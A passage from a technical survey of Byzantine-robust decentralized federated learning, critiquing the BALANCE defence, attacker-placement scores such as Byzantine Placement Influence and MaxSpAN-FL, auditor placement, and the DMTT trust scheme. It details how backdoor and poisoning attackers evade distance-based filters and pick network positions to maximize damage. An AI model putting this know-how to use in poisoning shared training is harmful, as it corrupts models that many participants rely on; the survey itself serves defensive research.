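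An attacker can also stay within the limit and push in the same direction every round. Suppose one of ten accepted neighbours is malicious and sends the node's own model plus a change of 30% of its length. The attacker's weight is 5%, so the node's model moves by 1.5% of its length. If neither training nor the honest neighbours pull it back, it moves about 30% in 20 rounds. The node never rejects the attacker, because it compares each new message with its own model, which has already moved. Shrinking the limit to 11% slows this drift to about a third of its initial speed.

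### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Fang and colleagues prove that each honest node's model approaches the best possible one up to a remaining error. They assume the following:

- The loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.
- Each honest node's training steps point, on average, in the direction that is right for everyone's data. This amounts to IID data.
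- Honest models have a length of at most $R$, and the slope of the loss at those models is at most $G$.
- The honest nodes remain connected when the attackers are removed.

After $T$ rounds, the expected excess loss is at most

$$(1-m\eta)^T E_0 + \frac{2L\eta\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{2\beta(1-\alpha)GR}{m\eta}$$

where $E_0$ is the excess loss at the start, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\sigma^2$ the randomness of the training steps, $m$ the minimum curvature of the bowl and $L$ its maximum. The first term disappears with training. The second comes from random variation, and the third from the neighbours' models. A second theorem drops the bowl shape, as neural networks require, and guarantees only that the model gets close to a point where the loss is nearly flat.

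Fang and colleagues stress that the error shrinks as fast as it would without attackers, which is true of the first term in their bound. The third term never shrinks, and at the settings of their own experiments it is too large to be informative. Because the slope of the loss is at most $G$, the excess loss cannot exceed $G^2/(2m)$, whatever the nodes do. The theorem requires $\eta \le 1/(4L)$, and $G$ need not exceed $2LR$ if the best model also has length at most $R$. The third term is then at least $8\beta(1-\alpha)$ times $G^2/(2m)$. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, that factor is 1.2, and smaller learning rates increase the ratio.

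The theorem also can't show that cooperation helps, so the case for BALANCE depends on the experiments. The third term counts every accepted model as potentially harmful, so the bound is lowest for $\alpha = 1$, when a node ignores its neighbours completely. The proof doesn't use the assumption that honest nodes remain connected.

### The 2024 evaluation

Fang and colleagues used five datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CelebA (face images classified by whether the person is smiling), phone sensor data from 30 people doing six activities, and a synthetic regression problem. The network had 20 nodes with ten links each, except for the phone data, which used 30 nodes with 15 links each. A fifth of the nodes were malicious. The data were non-IID except in the synthetic problem. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, 80% of the images of each class went to one small group of nodes. They ran each experiment ten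 times and report the highest error among honest nodes, a stricter measure than DART's average.

They tested nine attacks:

- Two poison the data, by relabelling one class as another or by replacing the images with strong noise.
- One sends random numbers with a standard deviation of about 14 instead of a model.
- Two come from Fang's 2019 study of CFL and target Krum and the trimmed mean.
- One trains a backdoor and multiplies the resulting model by the number of nodes.
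- One is adapted to BALANCE. The attacker knows the rule and all honest models, and makes small changes to those models to get past the test.
- The last two are A Little Is Enough and the dissensus attack.

The rival rules include UBAR and LEARN. UBAR selects the neighbours whose models are closest to the node's own, then keeps only those whose models have a lower loss than its own. LEARN exchanges updates several times per round and applies the trimmed mean. These are some of the results on MNIST, in percent. The last column gives the highest backdoor success rate at any honest node, and the other columns give the worst node's error.

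| Rule | No attack | Noisy images | Attack on trimmed mean | Adaptive attack | Dissensus | Backdoor ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 100 |
| Krum | 10 | 90 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 11 | 49 | 81 | 87 | 86 | 72 |
| Median | 14 | 45 | 63 | 66 | 87 | 1 |
| FLTrust | 10 | 90 | 88 | 10 | 12 | 73 |
| UBAR | 14 | 90 | 14 | 14 | 23 | 1 |
| LEARN | 10 | 30 | 57 | 44 | 69 | 3 |
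| Clipping | 10 | 10 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 1 |
| BALANCE | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

BALANCE is the only rule here without a serious failure. Its error stays far below the 29% error of nodes that train alone, so honest nodes still benefit from one another under attack. DART's results for Sentinel couldn't show this. On the other real datasets, BALANCE's error under attack was 16 to 17% for FashionMNIST, 4 to 5% for the phone data and 11 to 13% for CelebA. The backdoor's success rate never exceeded 2%.

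The comparison helped Krum, the trimmed mean and UBAR by giving them the true number of malicious neighbours, which BALANCE doesn't need. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) also found BALANCE ahead of UBAR, and attributes UBAR's weaker results to its reliance on an exact count. The results for clipping are harder to interpret, because Fang and colleagues describe the rule as limiting the length of each received model, whereas ClippedGossip limits the difference between the received model and the node's own. If their code follows that description, the 91% errors are not evidence against ClippedGossip.

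A distance test can easily stop several of the attacks. The distance between an honest model and a backdoored model multiplied by 20 is about 19 times the honest model's norm, which is over 60 times the initial limit. The low attack success rate therefore shows that BALANCE rejects models scaled up this much, but doesn't show that it can detect backdoors. Only the adaptive attack was designed to get past BALANCE, and it was meant to raise the overall error rather than plant a backdoor.

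The honest models were probably also unusually close together, because they started from identical parameters and trained with a very low learning rate of 0.0003. After 2,000 rounds, the error on MNIST was still 10%, while other studies of DFL reach about 3%. Honest models that have moved less from a common starting point are easier to tell apart from malicious ones.

Shrinking the limit made little difference. With a constant limit of 0.3, the error under the adaptive attack was 14% instead of 11%, and the other results hardly changed. Fang and colleagues argue that late attacks do less damage because the models have nearly converged. Their evidence is that an attack on the median raised the error from 14% to 55% when it ran only in the first half of training and to 38% when it ran only in the second, though that is still a large increase.

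BALANCE needs no more communication than plain averaging, but each node must receive a complete model before rejecting it. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) proposes that nodes first exchange short summaries of their models that roughly preserve the distances between them. A node then downloads only the models that look acceptable and applies the exact test to those.

### More attackers, other graphs and more uneven data

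Fang and colleagues varied the share of attackers on MNIST from 0 to 80%. They report that BALANCE was the only method to withstand 50% attackers, and that it withstood the adaptive attack even at 80%. With 80% attackers, only four nodes are honest, and each has fewer than two honest neighbours on average. The adaptive attackers send slightly altered versions of honest models, so a node that accepts them may still learn something useful, which could help explain the result.

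When 20% of the nodes were attackers, BALANCE's error stayed between 10 and 12% in a fully connected network, two kinds of random network and a ring. In the ring, using the median instead gave an error of 90% under every attack on the models themselves. Each node there takes the median of its two neighbours' models, leaving out its own. The median of two models is their average, so one malicious neighbour is enough to ruin it.

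When each node had training images of only three of the ten digits, BALANCE's error was 10% without an attack and at most 14% with one. A node that trained alone on three digits would misclassify at least about 70% of the test images, so this is good evidence that BALANCE can let nodes with very different data learn from each other. The median and UBAR had errors of 56% and 42% even without attackers, because they discarded too many honest models. BALANCE also still worked when each node had a 20% chance of dropping out of any round.

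The attackers' positions are less well covered. Fang and colleagues mark the malicious nodes in drawings of the networks but give no rule for choosing them, and Gabrielli and Tolomei describe the placement as ad hoc. Position hardly matters in a fully connected network, but four attackers in a ring can split the honest nodes into four groups or, if they sit side by side, leave them all connected. Fang and colleagues did vary, from 16% to 32%, the share of links that join a malicious node to an honest one in three random networks. BALANCE's error stayed at 10 to 11%, while the median's error under the attack on the trimmed mean rose from 41% to 88%. Gabrielli and Tolomei later found that backdoors were far more successful against BALANCE when they moved the attackers, though they used the looser limit of 1.5.

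### Stealthier backdoors

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested BALANCE against backdoors designed to survive aggregation. It used its own version of the rule because the original code isn't public. The network again had 20 nodes with ten links each, but only three attackers, active from round 30 to round 60. The nodes started from different parameters. One attack, Neurotoxin, makes small changes to selected parameters. The other two, A3FL and IBA, also optimize the mark that triggers the error. The table gives the highest ASR at any honest node, in percent, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. ABALANCE is a modified version of BALANCE proposed in *BackDFL*.

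| Attack | Rule | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | GTSRB, IID | GTSRB, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | BALANCE | 51 | 55 | 8 | 51 |
| | ABALANCE | 20 | 49 | 5 | 10 |
| A3FL | BALANCE | 49 | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| | ABALANCE | 46 | 49 | 5 | 7 |
| IBA | BALANCE | 73 | 86 | 47 | 57 |
| | ABALANCE | 90 | 91 | 8 | 37 |

These rates are far above the 1 to 2% of the 2024 evaluation, despite fewer attackers. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute such failures to contamination, in which a node's own model absorbs the backdoor as it spreads, and malicious models then look normal by comparison. Other defences were also weak on CIFAR-10, where IBA reached at least 68% against all 13 they tested. BALANCE blocked A3FL completely on a set of handwritten characters, so its success depends heavily on the task.

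ABALANCE sets the limit from the distances a node observes. It takes the median distance to the neighbours, adds a margin for the spread of those distances, and never lets the limit rise above the previous round's. This admits more honest models early on, when they still differ widely, but it also makes the node depend on its neighbours again. Attackers who form a majority around a node could send near-copies of its own model, which would pull the median down until the node rejected its honest neighbours. Since the limit can't rise again, the node would keep rejecting them unless their models moved closer to its own.

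## Byzantine Placement Influence: which nodes the attacker controls

In a ring of 20 nodes that used the BALANCE defence, four attackers planted a backdoor that succeeded 16% of the time on honest nodes. When Gabrielli and Tolomei moved the four attackers to other positions in the ring, with the same attack and defence, the backdoor succeeded 82% of the time. They chose the positions with a score called Byzantine Placement Influence, which estimates from the network graph alone how much malicious weight reaches the honest nodes during training.

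An attacker's position matters most when training is short or when the attack weakens as it spreads through the network. In a long run with plain averaging, an attacker who keeps sending malicious updates does about the same damage from any node in a connected network.

### Central nodes or distant ones

Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, put three attackers into a small-world network of 60 nodes with 12 neighbours each on average. The task was recognizing handwritten digits. Each attacker put a mark on half of its training images and multiplied its update by ten before sending it. Syros and colleagues compared random placement with four ways of picking important nodes:

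- Degree, the number of neighbours.
- PageRank, which ranks a node higher if other highly ranked nodes link to it.
- Effective network size, which is large if a node has many neighbours that aren't linked to one another.
- The clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a node's neighbours that are linked.

When the models had reached 90 to 93% accuracy, the backdoor was generally about twice as successful with the first three placements as with random placement. Once accuracy reached 97%, it was highly successful under every placement. Good positions thus helped the backdoor succeed earlier, which matters if the nodes stop training as soon as their accuracy looks good enough.

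Attackers needed to see only part of the network to choose effective positions. When they could see 20% of the nodes and chose the best positions among those, the backdoor succeeded 98% of the time after training converged, compared with 99% when they could see every node.

Syros and colleagues also conclude that scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many neighbours, are the most vulnerable. But their scale-free network had 576 links, while the small-world network had 360 and the random network had 166, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of hubs from the effect of density.

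The proposed defence limits the length of each neighbour's update to 0.1 and that of the node's own update to 1. With six attackers placed by PageRank, it reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero while accuracy reached 96%. A trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest values left the success rate at 100%. The limits cancel the tenfold boost and let a node's own update count up to ten times as much as a neighbour's, so the defence might work less well against attackers who send small updates.

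Attackers do more damage when they control the hubs, even when the other nodes use robust aggregation rules. In *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel (2024) trained 128 nodes on MNIST with Krum or the geometric median, while the attackers sent random numbers. In a scale-free network using Krum, accuracy was 95% without attackers and 87% when a randomly chosen 30% of the nodes were malicious. When the attackers were the 25% of nodes with the most neighbours, accuracy fell to 5% with Krum and 15% with the geometric median.

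The collapse was sudden, since taking over the top 5% of nodes had no effect and taking over the top 15% still left accuracy at 89%. By a rough calculation, the best-connected quarter of nodes has about 40% of all link ends in a scale-free network of this size where each new node arrives with ten links. Many honest nodes will then have a malicious majority among their neighbours by chance, which may explain the collapse because Krum doesn't work under that condition.

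The results for small-world networks are harder to use. Bhattacharya and colleagues put an attacker at one end of every shortcut (a link that the Watts–Strogatz method redirected). With 27% of the nodes malicious, they report accuracy of 78% for Krum and 80% for the geometric median in one place, but above 90% in another. They also increased the share of attackers by adding shortcuts, so the network changed at the same time.

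The most central nodes are often close together, in which case attackers who take them over mostly influence the same honest nodes. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks*, therefore spread the attackers out. Their method, MaxSpAN-FL, works as follows:

1. Divide the number of nodes by the number of attackers. For every node, mark out a region of about this size around it, starting with its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on.
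2. Choose the first attacker at random.
3. Add the node whose region overlaps least with the regions of the attackers chosen so far, and repeat until all attackers have a place.

The journal version, *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, adds a step in which attackers may move to new positions, so that the placement balances distance against centrality. It reports that this hybrid improved on rival placements by 14.5 to 46.2%, and by as much as 678.6%. These gains are relative, so the largest may reflect a weak rival more than a severe attack. For example, if a rival placement lowers accuracy by 1 point and the hybrid lowers it by 7.8 points, the gain is about 680%.

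The journal version also argues on theoretical grounds that the most central nodes are not the attacker's best choice. But it shows only that these nodes don't maximize a lower bound on the damage. The actual damage can be well above that bound, so the most central nodes could still cause the most damage.

### Deriving the influence score

Degree and distance are both substitutes for what an attacker wants, which is influence on honest nodes. Gabrielli and Tolomei derive that influence from the averaging process itself, under three assumptions:

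- The network stays the same throughout training, and the attacker can't change it.
- The attacker knows the whole network, and each malicious node knows which other nodes are malicious.
- Honest nodes use plain averaging, with fixed mixing weights.

Suppose every malicious node adds the same change $v$ to its model in each round. Let $\delta_i$ be the drift of node $i$, meaning the difference between its model and the one it would have had in a clean run. If one ignores how training reacts to the drift, averaging gives

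$$\delta_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\delta_j + v \sum_{k \in B} w_{ik}$$

where $B$ is the set of malicious nodes. The first term passes on drift from earlier rounds, and the second adds the new changes. There is no drift at the start, so after $T$ rounds

$$\delta_i = v \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k \in B} (W^t)_{ik}$$

Here $W$ is the table of mixing weights, and $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the weight with which a change at node $k$ reaches node $i$ after $t$ rounds of averaging. The score is the average of this sum over the set $H$ of honest nodes, without the factor $v$:

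$$\Phi_T(B) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \sum_{k \in B} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ik}$$

In the earlier line a–b–c, the end nodes keep 2/3 of their own model and every other weight is 1/3. If training lasts two rounds and the attacker controls the middle node b, a change there reaches node a with weight 1/3 after one round and 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3 after two. These weights add up to 2/3 for node a, and the total for c is the same, so the score is 0.67.

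If the attacker controls a instead, b's total is also 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. But nothing reaches c after one round, and only 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 does after two. The score is the average of 2/3 and 1/9, or 0.39.

Over two rounds, an attacker in the middle of the line therefore scores 71% higher than one at an end. Over 30 rounds, the scores are 10.0 and 9.5, a difference of only 5%. Each further round adds almost the same amount to both scores, because the attacker's earlier changes have by then spread evenly over the line. This agrees with the head start that Syros and colleagues observed, and with the proof mentioned earlier that the position of a node with wrong labels stops mattering in the long run under Metropolis weights.

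### Searching for the worst placement

There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five nodes out of 50. Calculating the score requires no training, but trying every combination still becomes impractical as networks grow. Gabrielli and Tolomei use two shortcuts. The greedy search adds one attacker at a time, always choosing the node that raises the score most. This takes 240 evaluations for five attackers among 50 nodes. The swap search starts from the greedy result and tries swapping each malicious node for each honest one. It makes the best swap and repeats the process until no single swap raises the score.

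A line of five nodes, numbered 1 to 5, shows why the swap search can help. Suppose there are two attackers and three rounds. The greedy search first picks node 3, the best single position. It then adds the best remaining node, which is either end, say node 1, for a score of 0.95. The swap search replaces node 3 with node 4, which raises the score to 1.09, and then node 1 with node 2, which raises it to 1.21. Nodes 2 and 4 are the best pair, but the greedy search can't find them because it never removes node 3. In larger networks, the swap search can also get stuck when raising the score requires replacing two or more nodes at once.

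### Tests on six kinds of network

The main experiments of Gabrielli and Tolomei have 50 nodes, five of them malicious, that train for 30 rounds on IID shares of MNIST with Metropolis weights. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The networks belong to six families, all with about four to five neighbours per node, so differences in density can't explain much of the result:

- Ring of cliques. Ten groups of five fully connected nodes form a ring, with one link between adjacent groups.
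- Dragonfly. The groups are the same, but each has links to four others.
- Scale-free. This is a Barabási–Albert network in which each new node arrives with two links.
- Communities. There are five groups of ten, with many links inside each group and few between groups, and some nodes have many more links than others.
- Core and periphery. Ten nodes form a dense core, and the other 40 have few links, mostly to the core.
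- Geometric. The nodes are random points in a square, and two nodes share a link if they are close enough.

In the untargeted attack, every attacker shifts its model in the same random direction, by 64 times the length of its own first model. In the backdoor attack, the attackers put a small white square on 20% of their training images, relabel those images as zeros, and otherwise train normally.

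The table compares four simple placements with the result of the swap search. Betweenness selects the nodes that lie on the largest share of shortest paths between other nodes. Accuracy losses are in percentage points and backdoor success rates (ASR) in percent, both averaged over the honest nodes.

| Network | Measure | Random | Degree | Betweenness | MaxSpAN-FL | Swap search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
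| Ring of cliques | Accuracy loss | 18.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| | ASR | 38.6 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly | Accuracy loss | 19.8 | 19.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| | ASR | 41.4 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Scale-free | Accuracy loss | 14.1 | 19.6 | 19.4 | 17.1 | 20.5 |
| | ASR | 19.7 | 49.6 | 47.7 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Communities | Accuracy loss | 16.1 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
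| | ASR | 27.2 | 56.0 | 53.4 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Core and periphery | Accuracy loss | 13.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| | ASR | 17.0 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
| Geometric | Accuracy loss | 15.2 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 18.4 | 20.6 |
| | ASR | 32.3 | 29.3 | 19.6 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

The swap search does more damage than any of the four simple placements in 11 of the 12 rows. Its lead over random placement is large in networks with hubs. In the scale-free network, it raises the accuracy loss from 14.1 to 20.5 points and the backdoor's success rate from 19.7% to 59.5%, both far beyond the margins of error. Its lead over the best simple placement is often within those margins. For example, choosing the five nodes with the most neighbours in the scale-free network gives a backdoor success rate of 49.6%, and the margin on the 59.5% is about 10 points either way. An attacker who recognizes the type of network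 can therefore get most of the benefit without the score, but the score works on all six types.

Position also matters more for the backdoor than for the untargeted attack. The untargeted attackers attack with the same strength throughout, whereas honest training weakens the backdoor as it spreads. In a ring with a single attacker, Gabrielli and Tolomei found that the backdoor survived for only some links from its source. The score doesn't account for this weakening, so its success in choosing positions for the backdoor is better evidence for it than its success with the untargeted attack, from which they derived it.

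Nodes that check the size of what they receive would easily detect a shift of 64 model lengths, so the accuracy losses show how a disturbance spreads through each network, not how much harm an attacker could do to such nodes. The direct test of whether a higher score means more drift covers only four placements, all on the ring of cliques. In that test, drift increased in the same order as the score.

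### Why degree works on some networks and fails on others

Metropolis weights offer a simple way to understand these results. Each column of the weight table adds up to 1, so a change at one node always has a total weight of 1 across the network, however often the nodes average. Whatever part of it doesn't reach honest nodes is with the attackers. With $m$ attackers among $n$ nodes, the score is therefore

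$$\Phi_T(B) = \frac{1}{n-m}\left(mT - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \in B} \sum_{k \in B} (W^t)_{ik}\right)$$

The double sum over $B$ is wasted influence. Some of it is weight that stays with or returns to the malicious node that sent it, and the rest goes to other malicious nodes. The attacker's best placement minimizes this sum.

Attackers at nodes with many neighbours waste less of their influence on themselves. A hub whose 20 neighbours all have fewer links gives each of them a weight of 1/21 and keeps 1/21, or 5%, for itself. A node whose only two neighbours are such hubs gives each a weight of 1/21 and keeps 19/21, or 90%. Most nodes in a scale-free network have few links, so a randomly placed attacker is likely to influence mainly itself for many rounds. This is why placing attackers by degree works much better than placing them randomly in scale-free, community and core–periphery networks.

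In the ring of cliques, every node has four or five neighbours, so degree hardly distinguishes between them. Degree and betweenness are both highest for the nodes that connect the groups, but there are 20 of these and only five attackers, so choosing by either measure may leave whole stretches of the ring without an attacker. In the geometric network, the nodes with the most neighbours tend to lie together in the most crowded part of the square, so much of their influence goes to one another. MaxSpAN-FL avoids this by spreading the attackers out, and it does well in both networks. In the scale-free network it does worse than choosing by degree, because a node far from the other attackers often has few links.

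The formula also limits what any placement can achieve. Five attackers in a fully connected network of 50 nodes score 3.0 over 30 rounds, wherever they are. In a sparser network with Metropolis weights, no placement can score more than about 3.01. A good placement removes the delay that a sparse network causes, but it gives attackers hardly more influence than they would have in a fully connected one. The measured losses fit this limit, ranging from 13.1 to 19.8 points with random placement but only from 20.5 to 21.3 points with the swap search.

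This doesn't contradict DART's finding that sparse networks suffer more under attack. The score is an average, so it doesn't show that some honest nodes are more exposed than others or that robust aggregation rules can fail suddenly.

### BALANCE with the attackers moved

The score assumes plain averaging, so Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested whether the placements still work when nodes filter what they receive. They used a random network and a ring from the original evaluation of BALANCE, each with 20 nodes and four attackers. They changed the attackers' positions but kept the attack and the rule the same. The table gives the backdoor's success rate.

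| Network | Original positions | Swap search |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

The ring's geometry makes such a difference plausible. Four attackers side by side have only two honest neighbours in total. If the attackers are evenly spaced, eight of the 16 honest nodes have a malicious neighbour, and the other eight are two links from an attacker.

The retest used a looser acceptance limit than the 2024 evaluation, and accepted neighbours supplied 75% of the new model instead of 50%. In a ring, a node that accepts both neighbours therefore takes 37.5% from each, compared with 33.3% under plain averaging with Metropolis weights. If the node rejects its honest neighbour and accepts the malicious one, the attacker supplies 75%. This may be why Gabrielli and Tolomei sometimes found higher attack success rates under BALANCE than under plain averaging.

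The retest also used a different backdoor attack, in which the attackers sent ordinary-sized models instead of the scaled-up ones used in the 2024 tests. Even with the attackers in their original positions, the backdoor succeeded far more often than it did in 2024. The retest is therefore good evidence that the attackers' positions can determine how safe BALANCE looks, but it doesn't show how BALANCE would perform with its original, stricter limit.

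An untargeted attack had similar results over 300 rounds. The attackers shifted their models by 2.5 times the length of their first model. They did little damage from the original positions, but from the new ones the loss of accuracy kept growing. A shift of this size should fail the acceptance test at the start. But the test compares the distance with the current length of the node's own model, and the attackers' shift stays the same, so the malicious models could begin to pass if honest models grew during training.

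### How realistic is an attacker who can choose?

Gabrielli and Tolomei ran all of these tests on MNIST, a simple task on which each node could learn a good deal from its own data, and used IID data in the main experiments. With non-IID data, the attacker's best position may also depend on which honest nodes hold data that counteract the attack. Syros and colleagues found that when the mix of classes differed between nodes, the backdoor depended more on how the data were distributed than on whether the attackers could see the whole network.

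The network is also fixed, and the attacker knows all of it. Experiments in which the attacker sees only 20% of the network suggest that partial knowledge may be enough. A changing network is a bigger obstacle, because a position that is useful in one round may be useless a few rounds later if nodes move or rewire their links. Gabrielli and Tolomei leave both cases to future work.

The score treats every node as equally easy to take over. A hospital at the centre of a research network may have better security than a small clinic at its edge, and an attacker who joins with false identities can link only to nodes that accept the connection. Gabrielli and Tolomei note that one could restrict the search to positions an attacker can realistically reach. Random placement remains a reasonable model of an attacker who takes whatever devices are easiest to infect, but testing a defence only that way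 does not show how well it works against an attacker who selects targets.

### Putting auditors at the hubs

A defender can also use knowledge of the network. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, propose that a fifth of the nodes act as auditors and test their neighbours' models for backdoors. Testing every model at every node would take a lot of computation, so they place the auditors to protect as much of the network as possible.

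They model how a backdoor spreads by assuming that each round of honest training removes a fixed share of it. If this share is 30%, a new backdoor signal keeps at most 70% of its strength at a direct neighbour and 24% at a node four links away. Unlike the influence score, this model accounts for erosion. In experiments with plain averaging, they ranked the nodes by predicted exposure and by actual backdoor success rate, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.49 for a text task and 0.68 for an image task. If there are no ties, the model puts about 75% of node pairs in the right order for the text task and 84% for the image task.

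The method aims to make every node an auditor or a neighbour of one. In a scale-free network, it favours nodes that have many neighbours or lie on many of the shortest paths in their surroundings, and it adds an auditor only if that would cover an unprotected node. In a random regular network, where every node has the same number of links, it chooses auditors only by how many unprotected nodes each candidate would cover.

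An auditor runs three tests on a neighbour's model, with inputs that it keeps secret:

- It feeds the model meaningless inputs, such as random words or a checkerboard. A clean model should be unsure what to answer, while a backdoored one may confidently choose the attacker's class.
- It adds small random changes to the model's internal representation of an ordinary input. The answer should stay much the same, but may change sharply if the attacker has trained the model to pass the first test.
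- It checks whether a few of the model's internal units respond much more strongly than the rest, as they may if they serve the backdoor.

The auditor turns the results into a trust score for each neighbour and averages only models from neighbours it trusts. Ordinary nodes run no tests. They give their own model a weight of 50%, auditors' models 45% and all other neighbours' models a combined 5%.

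Pan and Tang tested this with 20 nodes, four of them auditors, for 15 rounds. One task was to classify sentences from medical abstracts with a small language model, and the other was to recognize German traffic signs. The attackers disguised their updates to get past rules that compare distances or angles. FLAME is an earlier defence that uses clustering to separate malicious models from honest ones. These are the backdoor success rates with 30% attackers, averaged over three runs.

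| Task and network | Plain averaging | FLAME | Auditors at random | Auditors placed by topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, scale-free | 59.4% | 12.1% | 28.8% | 9.9% |
| Text, random regular | 75.4% | 7.1% | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Signs, scale-free | 59.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 4.1% |
| Signs, random regular | 72.6% | 13.7% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

In the scale-free network, accuracy on the text task was 70.7% with auditors placed by topology, 71.1% with plain averaging, and 62.1% with FLAME. Position made a clear difference in the scale-free networks but a less consistent one in the random regular network, which has no hubs. There, with 10 or 20% attackers on the traffic-sign task, randomly placed auditors did slightly better than those placed by topology.

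Three runs are few for results that vary this much. The 9.9% has a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Another set of runs, apparently with the same settings, averaged 14.0% with a standard deviation of 16.1 points.

It is also unclear how much the tests contribute. An auditor measures how far each neighbour's result lies from the median, in units of the median deviation, so at least half of the audited neighbours have a deviation of 1 or more on each test. A neighbour with a deviation of exactly 1 on all three tests gets a rating of $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. Its trust starts at 0.5 and moves towards that rating, and the auditor excludes it once its trust falls to 0.4 or below. Unless trust changes very slowly, auditors following the published formulas would soon exclude most honest neighbours too, and would train largely alone. Ordinary nodes would still benefit, because they take 45% of their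 new model from auditors and at most 5% from attackers. A run with the same weights but no tests would show how much of the protection comes from the weights.

The experiments also favour the auditors by assuming that every auditor is honest and that attackers always make up less than half of an auditor's neighbours. Putting auditors at the hubs therefore also keeps attackers out of the hubs, which are among the most damaging positions for an attacker in a scale-free network. Some of the advantage over random auditors may come from this rather than from better auditing. Pan and Tang didn't test an attacker who takes over the hubs first, or one who trains a backdoor to pass the three tests. They also warn that when the nodes' data differ enough, an auditor can't tell an unusual honest model from a malicious one.

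## DMTT: moving devices, differing data and false reports about the network

Phones, watches and cars move, so a device's neighbours keep changing, and it may need other devices' reports to learn which devices are connected. A malicious device can falsify those reports as well as its model. Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues built a defence for this situation, DMTT, and tested it on 100 simulated moving devices with non-IID data from activity sensors (*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, August 2026).

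Honest devices remained accurate even when 80% of devices were malicious. On one of the two datasets, however, they did no better than devices that train alone when more than 30% were malicious. The attackers in these tests were also very easy to recognize.

### Why differing data hide an attacker

Honest nodes with very different data produce very different models. If some honest models are as far from a defence's reference as the malicious ones, no distance limit can separate honest models from malicious ones.

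Peng and colleagues measured this overlap for a node with flipped labels. They compared how far the poisoned node and the most unusual honest node each were from the average honest update. The honest node's distance grew as the data became more uneven. When every node held different classes, the two distances were of the same order of magnitude.

Another experiment trained nodes in a line where the poisoned node cut the honest ones off from each other. With IID data, every aggregation rule came close to the accuracy of a run without attackers, because each node could learn the task alone. With different classes on every node, five robust rules lost much accuracy and plain weighted averaging did best. The robust rules probably discarded the models that carried information about the classes a node lacked.

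Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRANITE* that checks of a model's performance, such as Sentinel's loss check, have the same problem. For example, the model from a watch whose owner mostly cycles may perform as badly as a poisoned one when tested on data from a device whose owner mostly walks.

### How a device decides whom to learn from

DMTT starts with link reliability. Each device keeps a score $p$ for every neighbour and updates it in each round:

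$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,p + 0.1\,a$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the neighbour acknowledged the latest message and 0 if it didn't. An acknowledgement raises a score of 0.80 to 0.82, and a missing one lowers it to 0.72. The score measures the quality of the connection, not the neighbour's honesty.

When a device notices a link appear or disappear, it sends its neighbours a report with a version number and a signature, preferably from both ends of the link. The signature stops others from forging the report, and the version number lets receivers discard old reports that an attacker sends again, but neither stops a device from sending false reports about its own links.

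Receivers therefore wait for corroboration. They give each report more weight if they trust its source and less if it has passed through many devices. For each link, they add up the weight for and against its existence:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{support}}{\text{support} + \text{opposition}}$$

Suppose three devices with a trust of 0.9 confirm a link and two with a trust of 0.1 deny it. If all five are equally close, the confidence is 2.7/2.9, or 93%. A device accepts the link only if the confidence is high enough and enough different neighbours confirm it. It doesn't map the whole network. According to earlier theory that Vaishnav and colleagues cite, mapping it reliably with $k$ malicious nodes requires a network that stays connected after losing any $2k$ nodes, which sparse mobile networks rarely do.

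A device bases its trust in each neighbour on that neighbour's past reports. It keeps one total for confirmed reports, $\alpha$, and another for contradicted ones, $\beta$. In each round it multiplies both by 0.9, so that old evidence fades, and adds the new evidence. The trust score is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, with a penalty if there is too little evidence to be sure.

In the tests, the evidence came from the list of current neighbours that every device sends to its neighbours. If device 12 has just exchanged messages with device 40, then 40's list must include 12. The malicious devices listed only one another, so if 40 was malicious, 12 could detect that its own name was missing and record a contradiction, without a map of the network or a third party. If both totals start at 1, a device that sends a false list in every round has a trust score of 0.23 after two rounds, below the 0.25 that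 DMTT requires.

The last step is to check the neighbour's model, using a method from Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Evidential Trust-Aware Model Personalization in Decentralized Federated Learning for Wearable IoT*. The method, MURMURA, trains networks to output an amount of evidence for each class instead of just a probability. For $K$ classes with a total evidence of $E$, the uncertainty is

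$$u = \frac{K}{K+E}$$

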